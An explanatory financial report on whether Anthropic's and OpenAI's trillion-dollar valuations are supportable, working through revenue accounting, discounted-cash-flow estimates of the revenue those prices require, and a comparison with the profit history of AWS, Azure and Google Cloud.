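# Whether frontier AI companies can support their valuations, and the comparison with AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

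## What frontier AI companies sell and what investors pay for them

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models and sells access to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do little else. Google, which makes the Gemini models, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also train such models but have other large businesses.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is reportedly trying to raise money at $1.25 trillion. Companies valued this highly usually make large profits, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had a small operating loss and OpenAI a very large one. Defenders of the valuations often point to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing power, storage and software from their own data centres. These cloud businesses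 also needed enormous amounts of capital and had only a few serious competitors, and they became very profitable. Whether AI models will become as profitable depends on costs, customers and contracts, which are easier to judge once it is clear what the companies sell and what they count as revenue.

### Products

The most familiar product is the chatbot subscription. A person pays a monthly fee for better models and higher limits, or an employer pays for each member of staff. Many people use the free versions instead, and OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 to earn money from them. By August, the company said ads were on track to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is about 2% of OpenAI's annualized sales in September.

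Software developers write programs that send text to a model over the internet and get text back. The AI company charges them by the token, the unit in which models read and write. An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word, and companies list prices in dollars per million tokens. A developer's bill therefore rises with use, whereas a subscriber pays the same fee for light or heavy use.

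Agents have driven much of the recent growth. An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, running programs, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. Coding agents write and test software, and office agents do similar work on documents and spreadsheets. An agent can use far more tokens than a conversation because the model rereads files and earlier steps as it works. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the public in mid-2025. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, its sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's total at the time. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth.

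Anthropic has always focused more on business customers and OpenAI more on consumers, but the difference is shrinking. OpenAI's president said in early November that most of its revenue now comes from enterprises, as Landymore also noted.

Anthropic's customer base is fairly concentrated. Five customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the company's prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That works out at roughly $8 billion. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three companies that compete with it for users. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

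### Training, inference and compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The developer first trains the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then trains it on tasks that a person or a program can grade. Training uses large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before the model brings in any revenue.

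Inference means running the finished model for users. Every token the model produces takes a fresh calculation, so the cost rises with use, whereas one more copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing. Compute usually means the chips and data-centre capacity that training and inference need, and the cost of using them. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a company short of compute has to choose between serving current customers and training the next model.

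Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Google designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and can pay for training out of search advertising. It also competes with Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models and owns shares in the company. SpaceX runs data centres for xAI's models and launches rockets. Anthropic is therefore the first "pure-play" maker of frontier models on the stock market, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion, but investors' valuation of xAI can't be worked out from that figure, nor can their valuation of Gemini from Google's share price. Of these companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI are valued almost entirely for their AI models.

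### From $183 billion to $1.5 trillion

A private company's valuation is the price investors pay per share when it sells new shares, multiplied by its total number of shares. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in December 2025. It rose to $380 billion in a February 2026 funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, after raising $122 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

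Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on October 26, planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough for it to increase both the number of shares and the price, and on November 18 it set the offering at 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic sold about 956 million of these itself, for $79.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold the rest, so some accounts put the offering at $81 billion. Both figures exceed the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Seven partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

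Investors got a claim on future profits and very little control. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the board, and one share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

Anthropic's headline valuation of $1.5 trillion is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others may later receive through options and similar rights. It implies about 18 billion shares. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* set out the difference between this count and the number of existing shares a week before the offering. About 13.1 billion shares would exist once the offering was complete, and at $83 apiece those come to a little under $1.1 trillion. Private funding rounds conventionally use the fully diluted count too, so the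 $380 billion, $965 billion and $1.5 trillion valuations can be compared directly.

Stock-market reports usually use the smaller share count, and people confuse the two. On December 3 the shares closed at $121.04, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) used that price to value the company at $1.58 trillion. The same day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion, with the shares at about $122. Both figures are correct, but they use different share counts. Comparing the $1.58 trillion with the offering's $1.5 trillion would suggest that the stock had gained 5% in two weeks, when it had gained 46%.

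Anthropic's share price fell before it rose. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and were still below $83 at the close on November 25. Six sessions of gains then added nearly 50%, or about half a trillion dollars on the smaller count. The offering put only about 7.5% of the existing shares into public hands, so trading in a small fraction of the company sets the price for all of it. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will have to buy some of those shares when Anthropic joins the index on December 21.

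OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. The $1.25 trillion is a target valuation for a funding round of up to $20 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) called the figures unverified and reported doubts among investors about the fundraising.

### What counts as revenue

Recognised revenue, the figure in a company's accounts, is payment for what the company delivered during the period, measured under accounting rules. Fast-growing companies prefer to quote a run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

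Run rate and recognised revenue can be very far apart. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion by late May, while its recognised revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion. The $11.5 billion the company later reported for the quarter supports these run rates. Those for April and May imply sales of about $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion in those months, which leaves about $5.1 billion for June. That is a run rate of $61 billion, consistent with the $65 billion Anthropic reached in July. But a run rate predicts the next year's revenue only if the next eleven months are at least as good as the last one, and customers who pay by the token usually haven't committed to keep spending that much. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also pointed out that companies define run rate differently, with some annualising recent revenue and others recent bookings.

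Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud marketplace and the cloud provider keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of expense, which is called gross reporting. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps, which is called net reporting. Profit is the same either way. A company reports gross if it is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, and net if it is an agent in someone else's sale. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quoted the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who said that two companies with the same business model can come to different conclusions.

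The choice between gross and net reporting has a fairly small effect on Anthropic's revenue. A Reuters analysis, in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, found that Anthropic pays partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue last year. Net reporting would therefore lower its total revenue by about 8%. A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios the reduction would be 6% to 10%.

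The accounting method seems to matter a great deal for OpenAI's reported revenue. In September 2026 the company indicated to investors that its annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion, but on October 8 the figure for the same month turned out to be about $50 billion. Landymore wrote that people took the gap as an admission of weakness in the AI business. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) instead attributes the gap to OpenAI having "grossed up" the higher number to imitate Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies directly.

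OpenAI's later results support the lower figure of $50 billion. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September, leaving about $2.1 billion each for July and August, which is less than the monthly average of the previous quarter. A run rate of $50 billion would mean $4.2 billion in September and about $2.9 billion in each of the other two months, which is plausible for a growing company. OpenAI therefore did not lose sales between September and October, because the $70 billion figure did not follow its own method of counting revenue.

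The gap is still oddly large. If OpenAI's partners kept 16%, as Anthropic's do, a $20 billion difference would require $125 billion of partner sales a year, more than the entire grossed-up figure. Either partners keep a far larger share of what customers pay for OpenAI's models (at 80%, $25 billion of sales would be enough), or OpenAI leaves some partner sales out altogether. The source who spoke to Reuters said only that the discrepancy "mainly" came from the comparison with Anthropic, and OpenAI did not comment.

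### Prices beside revenue

The usual way to compare such prices is to divide the valuation by a year's revenue. These companies are growing so fast that last year's revenue is almost useless, so the table multiplies the latest quarter's revenue by four. This is also a kind of run rate, but it uses recognised revenue and covers three months rather than one. All the Anthropic valuations are fully diluted, and those for November 19 and December 3 scale the $1.5 trillion by the share price. Three of the quarterly figures are derived from other reported totals.

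| Date (2026) | Price | Valuation | Latest quarter's revenue | Multiple of annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, private round | $380 billion | $2.1 billion (Q4 2025) | 45 |
| March | OpenAI, private round | $852 billion | $5.7 billion (Q1) | 37 |
| May | Anthropic, private round | $965 billion | $4.8 billion (Q1) | 50 |
| November 18 | Anthropic, offering at $83 | $1.5 trillion | $17.0 billion (Q3) | 22 |
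| November 19 | Anthropic, close near $97 | $1.75 trillion | $17.0 billion (Q3) | 26 |
| December 3 | Anthropic, close at $121 | $2.2 trillion | $17.0 billion (Q3) | 32 |
| December | OpenAI, reported target | $1.25 trillion | $10 billion (Q3) | 31 |

Between May and the offering, Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half, but its multiple of sales fell by more than half because quarterly revenue had grown three and a half times. Investors who bought at $83 paid less for each dollar of sales than those in May, but they were also buying slower growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and about 47% from the second to the third (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Even 47% a quarter, if it lasted, would multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Since the offering, the multiple has risen from 22 to 32, entirely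 because the share price rose.

Counting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis, closer to OpenAI's method, would lower its third-quarter revenue to about $15.6 billion and raise its multiple at the offering from 22 to 24. OpenAI is reportedly asking for a multiple of 31. Its March round, at $852 billion, valued it at 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, close to the multiple buyers paid for Anthropic at $83.

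## How much revenue a trillion-dollar valuation requires

Prices of 22 or 32 times a year's sales make sense only if the companies become much larger and more profitable. Investors can estimate the revenue a company will need to justify today's price by working backwards through discounted cash flow, a standard method for turning a forecast of future cash into a price today.

### From future cash to a price

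Money that arrives later is worth less than money now. An investor who can earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk could turn $100 into $110 by next year, so a promise of $110 next year is worth $100 today, and a promise of $110 in ten years is worth only about $42. The 10% is the cost of capital, the yearly return investors require for bearing a company's risk. Investors require a higher return from a riskier company, so they will pay less for the same forecast cash flows.

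A company's valuation depends on its free cash flow, which is what remains of a year's sales after operating costs, taxes and the investment needed for growth. An analyst forecasts free cash flow for each future year, divides each amount by (1 + cost of capital) once for every year until it arrives, and adds up the results.

Analysts can't forecast every future year separately, so they usually stop after about ten years and assume steady growth from then on. A stream of cash that grows steadily forever is worth next year's cash divided by the difference between the cost of capital, which is the return investors require, and the growth rate. If investors require 8% and free cash flow grows by 4% a year, the company is worth 25 times next year's free cash flow, a ratio called the terminal multiple. If they require 10%, the multiple falls to about 17.

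For a young company, most of the value comes from that final step. Anthropic plans to spend heavily on compute, so its shareholders can expect little cash in the next few years. Almost all of its $1.5 trillion valuation therefore depends on cash they would receive after that.

### The calculation in reverse

If investors want 10% a year and the company pays them nothing along the way, the company itself has to gain 10% in value every year. A price of $1.5 trillion then has to become about $3.9 trillion after ten years. Dividing that by the terminal multiple gives the cash flow or profit the company must earn by then. Dividing again by the margin, the share of revenue it keeps, gives the revenue:

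required revenue = price × (1 + cost of capital)^years ÷ (terminal multiple × margin)

If buyers in 2036 pay 25 times free cash flow, Anthropic will need $156 billion of free cash flow to support its valuation. That requires about $620 billion of revenue if it keeps 25% of revenue as free cash flow. If buyers instead pay 14.4 times after-tax profit, Anthropic will need $270 billion of profit, which requires about $900 billion of revenue at a 30% after-tax margin.

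The second version's multiple of 14.4 times profit fits a company that grows 4% a year, reinvests about 15% of its profit to do so, and is still risky enough for investors to require a 10% return. After that reinvestment, a 30% profit margin leaves a free cash flow margin of about 25%, the same as in the first version. The two versions therefore differ mainly in how much investors pay in 2036 for each dollar of free cash flow, which is $25 in the first and about $17 in the second. The higher multiple is normal for a mature company whose investors accept an 8% return. *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, by New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran, estimated roughly that return for the average US company in November 2025. The gap between $620 billion and $900 billion thus depends mostly on whether investors will see Anthropic as an ordinary company by 2036.

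Both figures are large even by the standards of the biggest technology companies. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) lists Alphabet's latest annual profit as $132 billion on $403 billion of revenue, and Apple's as $112 billion on $416 billion. If inflation is 2.5% a year, as Damodaran assumes, the profits required in 2036 are worth about $122 billion and $211 billion in today's money. The lower figure is slightly less than Alphabet earns now, and the higher is 60% more.

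Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Reaching $620 billion in ten years would take growth of about 25% a year, and $900 billion would take about 29%. Amazon came close to the lower rate from a similar starting point, with sales rising from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, or almost 24% a year. But its operating profit in 2022 was only about 2% of sales, so it fell short of the profit margin this formula assumes.

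The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows use different valuations: Anthropic's at the close on December 3, and the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI is reportedly seeking. OpenAI's growth rates start from annualized revenue of $40 billion, four times its third-quarter revenue.

| Price and assumptions | Value needed at the end | Revenue at 25 × free cash flow, 25% margin | Revenue at 14.4 × profit, 30% margin | Yearly growth needed |
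|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion, 10 years, 10% | $3.9 trillion | $620 billion | $900 billion | 25% or 29% |
| $1.5 trillion, 10 years, 13% | $5.1 trillion | $815 billion | $1.2 trillion | 28% or 33% |
| $1.5 trillion, 15 years, 10% | $6.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.45 trillion | 20% or 23% |
| $2.2 trillion, 10 years, 10% | $5.7 trillion | $910 billion | $1.3 trillion | 30% or 34% |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 10 years, 10% | $3.2 trillion | $520 billion | $750 billion | 29% or 34% |

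Raising the cost of capital from 10% to 13% adds 31% to the required revenue. A five-year delay adds 61%, because investors want five more years of return on money they have already put in. With the delay, the company can grow more slowly, but it has to grow for longer and end up much larger.

The fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion is the better starting point because, over ten years, most of the options and similar rights will probably become shares, entitling their holders to part of the profit. Using the smaller share count, which put Anthropic at a little under $1.1 trillion in the offering, would lower the required revenue by more than a quarter.

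The formula also leaves out cash that passes between the company and its shareholders in the meantime. *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues* includes a simple correction and applies it to the chipmaker Nvidia. At a price of $5 trillion and a required return of 9%, Nvidia would need $483 billion of revenue if it had already stopped growing quickly. If its growth took five years to slow and it paid out nothing during that time, it would need $744 billion. If it instead paid shareholders 2% of its value each year, its price would have to rise by only 7% a year, and it would need $678 billion.

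Anthropic is more likely to need the opposite correction, because it has repeatedly raised money by selling shares and also pays employees in them. If the number of shares grows 2% a year, the company's value has to grow 12% a year for each existing share to gain 10%. The $620 billion then becomes about $745 billion.

### Damodaran's two estimates

In August 2026, when Anthropic's backers expected an offering at $2 trillion, Damodaran estimated the revenue needed to justify that price in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). He assumed a 30% after-tax operating margin, which he considered a premium one, and a 10% cost of capital. Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market took ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen. The multiple of 14.4 in the examples above comes from these figures. Scaling them to a $1.5 trillion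 price gives the $900 billion and $1.45 trillion in the table.

After Anthropic published its prospectus, Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, did the calculation forwards. He forecast the business first and then worked out a price, $1.48 trillion, three weeks before the company set its offering at almost exactly that valuation. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his estimate, lists the main inputs:

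| Input | Damodaran's assumption |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | about $1 trillion |
| Best and worst cases for that revenue | $1.5 trillion and $200 billion |
| Operating margin | 27.5% |
| Revenue gained per dollar invested | $3 |
| Cost of capital | 9.74% |

Reaching $1 trillion in revenue in 2036 would require growth of about 31% a year from the current $68 billion. Damodaran found reasons for both optimism and doubt in the prospectus. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it was a year earlier, and the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude had risen from under 100 to 1,900. But growth slowed in the third quarter, which he attributed to OpenAI gaining market share, a shortage of compute, and some businesses moving to cheaper open models.

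The assumed investment is surprisingly low for such a capital-intensive industry. If each dollar invested adds three dollars of yearly revenue, adding $930 billion takes about $310 billion over the decade. Anthropic's accounts show very little investment so far because the company rents most of its compute, and Damodaran pointed out that its real outlay appears in contracts for future years. Rent is an operating cost, so it reduces the margin. Anthropic therefore has to reach the 27.5% margin after paying for its data centres, including the ones that train new models, and it is still far below that.

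As for risk, Damodaran noted that Anthropic is rated BB+, one step below investment grade. He also thought businesses might cut spending on AI agents in a recession, though nobody has yet seen whether they would. His 9.74% cost of capital is higher than an average company's but lower than many investors would want from a business with so short a record.

The short formula gives a lower value than Damodaran's. If the 27.5% margin is before tax, as operating margins usually are, and tax takes a quarter of it, profit in 2036 is about $206 billion. At 14.4 times profit, discounted to today, the company is worth about $1.2 trillion. The other $300 billion in his valuation has to come from a higher multiple in 2036, cash the business earns before then, or money it already has. Damodaran put its cash balance at $114 billion before the offering and expected the offering to add about $100 billion.

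Damodaran's range of outcomes is more informative than the $1.48 trillion figure. If value is proportional to 2036 revenue, his worst case is worth about $300 billion, below the valuation investors paid in February, and his best case about $2.2 trillion. The best case matches the fully diluted valuation at the December 3 share price, so buyers at that price were paying for roughly that outcome, unless they expected higher margins or accepted a lower return. The $300 billion is probably too high, because a company that misses its revenue forecast by 80% is unlikely to reach its forecast margin.

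### Other estimates, and one that investors can already check

Chan Ahn, who runs the investment firm Tessera PE, estimated a much lower revenue requirement for the same $2 trillion price that Damodaran examined in August. According to Webull's *Anthropic's $2 Trillion Valuation Faces a Reality Check*, Ahn calculated that Anthropic would need $725 billion of revenue by 2036 if investors required a 10% return, or about $950 billion if they required 13%. He assumed a free cash flow margin of 25% and a valuation of 25 times free cash flow. Over a full ten years, those inputs give about $830 billion and $1.09 trillion. Ahn's figures are consistent with a period of roughly eight and a half to nine years, or with some cash being paid out before the end. Even after adjusting for this, most of the difference between his estimate and Damodaran's comes from Ahn's higher multiple.

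Ahn thought investors could reasonably bet on Anthropic's growth or on its margin. "Underwriting both at once is the leap being asked of public investors," he said. In the formula, either can make up for a shortfall in the other, so halving the margin doubles the required revenue. In practice, growth can lower the margin, since a company often grows by cutting prices or spending more on research and sales.

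A fall in gross margin can also cut profit by a much larger proportion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and it has to cover research, marketing and overheads. If those take 20% of revenue, a drop in gross margin from 45% to 35% cuts profit from 25% of revenue to 15%, a fall of two fifths. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, estimated that the company's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. It estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if its gross margin were below 35%.

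The investment firm Coatue forecast Anthropic's finances in January 2026, shortly before it helped lead the company's funding round at a $380 billion valuation. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) reports figures from Coatue's presentation to prospective investors. Coatue expected Anthropic to have $200 billion of revenue and $48 billion of EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) in 2031. It valued the company at $1.995 trillion in 2030, about 41 times the following year's EBITDA.

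That would have returned roughly 40% a year, before any dilution, to someone who bought at $380 billion. Someone who bought at $1.5 trillion in November and sold at Coatue's price at the end of 2030 would make only about 7% a year. Coatue's result also depends heavily on the multiple. At 25 times EBITDA, the same business would be worth $1.2 trillion, less than buyers paid in the offering.

Coatue's forecast for Anthropic's 2026 revenue was far too low. Coatue expected $18 billion for the year and a run rate of $30 billion at the end of it. Anthropic reached that run rate in April, and its revenue for the first nine months was about $33 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, almost three times the forecast. Coatue also expected an EBITDA loss of $14 billion. That is harder to check before the year ends, but Damodaran put the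 operating loss for the first half at a little over $8 billion, after removing a large accounting charge.

A well-informed investor with money at stake, forecasting less than a year ahead, underestimated Anthropic's sales by a factor of almost three. Anyone who had rejected the $380 billion price because $18 billion of sales could not support it would have missed a large gain. But an error that large is also a reason to distrust precise figures for 2036.

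In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the annual return from buying Anthropic at $2 trillion and found that it depends heavily on next year's revenue. The calculation assumes that after next year, revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% that US government bonds pay. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, based on the slowest of eight growth rates measured in the company's record, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%. Buying at $1.5 trillion would add roughly three percentage points to each return.

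### The objection that nobody can know the inputs

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks valuations of this kind are mostly pointless for a company like Anthropic. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), he put his own valuation at under $1 billion and said he had no cash-flow model to support it. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the arithmetic, and that nobody has a good way to choose them. An analyst can perhaps forecast a mature electricity utility, but Anthropic's main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and the industry's technological leader can change within months.

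The record so far gives him a lot of support. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) puts Anthropic's quarterly revenue at $376 million at the start of 2025, and revenue has since grown 45-fold. Forecasts of the share price have also been too low. In April 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch's middle estimate of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading was $643 billion, with only a 10% chance of more than $1.04 trillion (*Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement*, 2026). The company closed that day at $1.28 trillion, on the smaller share count.

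Phalippou is less convincing when he suggests that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably depends on whether the analyst assumes perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. With a 10% cost of capital, that change raises the terminal multiple by 8%, from 14.3 to 15.4. Damodaran's best-case revenue is seven and a half times his worst case. The uncertainty about Anthropic is mainly about ordinary business facts, such as how much it will sell and how much it will keep as profit, and people can collect evidence on those.

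Phalippou's estimate of what the price requires is also too low. He calculated that a $1.4 trillion company valued at 25 times earnings needs $56 billion of profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. Gerut used the average multiples of large technology companies to estimate that a $2 trillion price requires $59 billion to $79 billion of profit. These profits would support the prices if Anthropic were earning them now. If Anthropic took ten years to reach $56 billion of profit and investors still paid 25 times earnings, the company would be worth the same $1.4 trillion and its shareholders would have earned nothing. To give them a return of 10% a year, Anthropic would need about $725 billion of revenue in ten years, using Phalippou's multiple and margin.

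Damodaran shares some of this scepticism about how investors set prices. He distinguishes valuing a company, by estimating the cash it will generate, from pricing it, by looking at what people pay for similar companies. Before the prospectus came out, he predicted that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them, using measures such as run rates.

A Reuters report carried by Euronext in August described investors applying a multiple to Anthropic's forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion. According to Outlook Business, they compared Anthropic with the software company Palantir, valued at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and with SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare, each valued at 41.6 times. Applied to Anthropic's revenue of about $50 billion this year, those multiples give $2.1 trillion to $2.7 trillion, which makes the offering at $1.5 trillion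 look cheap.

But the comparison works only if the other three companies are sensibly priced, and their prices also depend on hopes of future growth. Pricing also reflects the market's mood. Damodaran (2026) noted in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that the Nasdaq fell by close to 6% on November 5, about a week after his valuation. A fall like that lowers the comparison companies' multiples, and therefore the price this method gives for Anthropic, even if nobody has changed a forecast of its sales.

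### Uses of the calculation

Phalippou does accept valuation in private equity, where a buyer writes a business plan, decides how long to hold the company, and works out the highest price that still gives the target return. The buyer can later compare the results with the plan. The required-revenue formula closely resembles this method. It has a holding period, a target return and a selling price, and it produces a revenue figure that people can debate and eventually check. It doesn't require a forecast of Anthropic's cash flows in 2045 beyond what the terminal multiple implies.

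Damodaran tests such figures by asking whether they are possible, then plausible, then probable. In late 2025 he calculated that Nvidia, then worth $4.3 trillion, needed about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of about 26% a year. He judged that possible and plausible, but rising competition made him doubt that it was probable. Anthropic needs to grow at a similar rate for twice as long, from a smaller base and without Nvidia's profits.

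The valuations are harder to justify when the revenue that each company needs is added up. Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would together need $1.1 trillion or $1.65 trillion of revenue in 2036, depending on the multiple. In August, Damodaran calculated that all companies selling AI products would together need $5 trillion of yearly revenue after ten years, based on a combined price of $5 trillion and an average margin of 20%. He estimated their current revenue at about $250 billion. Each company's target may look plausible to its shareholders while the total exceeds what customers will ever spend, which Damodaran calls the "big market delusion".

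Investors can also check the calculation against Anthropic's revenue in 2028, long before 2036. Steady growth of 25% to 29% a year would bring that revenue to a little over $100 billion. If revenue instead reaches the $190 billion to $200 billion investors were using in August, it will need to grow by only about 16% to 21% a year over the next eight years to support the offering price. If revenue in 2028 is only $100 billion, it will still need to grow by 26% to 32% a year over those eight years, from a much larger base.

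## How AWS, Azure and Google Cloud earn their profits

Damodaran forecasts that Anthropic will keep 27.5% of its revenue as operating profit in 2036. AWS has kept at least that share in most years since 2018, and it kept 39% in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating profit that quarter, $17.8 billion, was larger than Anthropic's revenue. A capital-intensive computing business can therefore earn the margins that AI investors hope for. But Google Cloud lost money for years before it became profitable, and cloud providers earn some of their profit because customers find it hard to leave.

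### From 2006 to the first reported profits

AWS launched its main storage and computing services in 2006. Storage cost 15 cents per gigabyte per month, and a small virtual computer cost 10 cents an hour. A start-up that would once have bought its own servers could rent computing and storage with a credit card and pay only for what it used. Google launched its first cloud service in 2008, and Microsoft opened Azure to paying customers in 2010.

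Amazon didn't publish AWS's profits for its first nine years. Outsiders could see low prices, frequent price cuts and heavy spending on data centres, and many assumed the business earned little or lost money. In April 2015 Amazon began reporting AWS's results separately. AWS had earned $265 million on sales of $1.57 billion in the first quarter, a margin of 17%, and Amazon's shares rose 14% the next day.

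The 17% margin excluded stock-based pay. Amazon later included it, which put AWS's margin for all of 2014 at about 10%. AWS was therefore profitable in 2014 on revenue of $4.6 billion, while Anthropic lost money on the same revenue in 2025.

Google Cloud took much longer than AWS to become profitable. The figures below come from Amazon's and Alphabet's annual reports. Alphabet's figures include Google's office software as well as its cloud platform.

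| Year | AWS revenue | AWS operating margin | Google Cloud revenue | Google Cloud operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.6 billion | 10% | not reported | not reported |
| 2018 | $25.7 billion | 28% | $5.8 billion | −74% |
| 2020 | $45.4 billion | 30% | $13.1 billion | −43% |
| 2022 | $80.1 billion | 29% | $26.3 billion | −11% |
| 2023 | $90.8 billion | 27% | $33.1 billion | 5% |
| 2024 | $107.6 billion | 37% | $43.2 billion | 14% |

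Google Cloud lost around $20 billion in the five years to 2022. Its losses shrank over that period because its revenue grew four and a half times while its costs grew a little under three times. Google could afford the losses because of its income from search advertising.

Google, one of the richest companies in the world, lost $20 billion trying to win cloud customers. Over the same period, AWS's profit margin barely changed and stayed above 25%.

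An accounting change helped Google Cloud become profitable. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, so a $60 server adds $15 a year to costs over four years but only $10 over six. At the start of 2023, Alphabet raised its estimate of server life from four years to six, which cut company-wide costs that year by $3.9 billion. Google Cloud's profit for the year was $1.7 billion. Alphabet did not say how much of the saving went to the cloud business, but without the change its first profit might well have come later. Amazon made a similar change in 2024, from five years to six, but the saving of about $3 billion was only a fifth of that year's rise in AWS's profit.

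### The latest results

Amazon (2026) reported in October that AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Google Cloud's operating profit had tripled in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The market shares in the table are Synergy Research Group's estimates, which *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) compares with those of a year earlier.

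| Third quarter of 2026 | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.0 billion | $33.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Operating profit | $17.8 billion | not reported | $11.1 billion |
| Operating margin | 39% | not reported | 36% |
| Operating margin a year earlier | 35% | not reported | 24% |
| Share of world market | 26% | 19% | 16% |
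| Share a year earlier | 29% | 20% | 13% |

Microsoft doesn't report Azure's profit separately. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) lists $40.6 billion of operating income next to Azure's name, but explains that the figure is for a wider segment. It is more than Azure's entire revenue. The segment, which includes Microsoft's office software for businesses, had revenue of $76.8 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. If the rest of the segment had a margin of 60% to 70%, Azure's margin would be between 30% and 43%. That range is consistent with the margins of AWS and Google Cloud, but it depends entirely on the guess about the other products.

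Google now sells complete systems built around its AI chips, called TPUs, as well as renting the chips out. Its cloud chief called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). A hardware buyer pays once rather than every month, so the 103% growth in Google Cloud's sales probably overstates the growth of its rental business.

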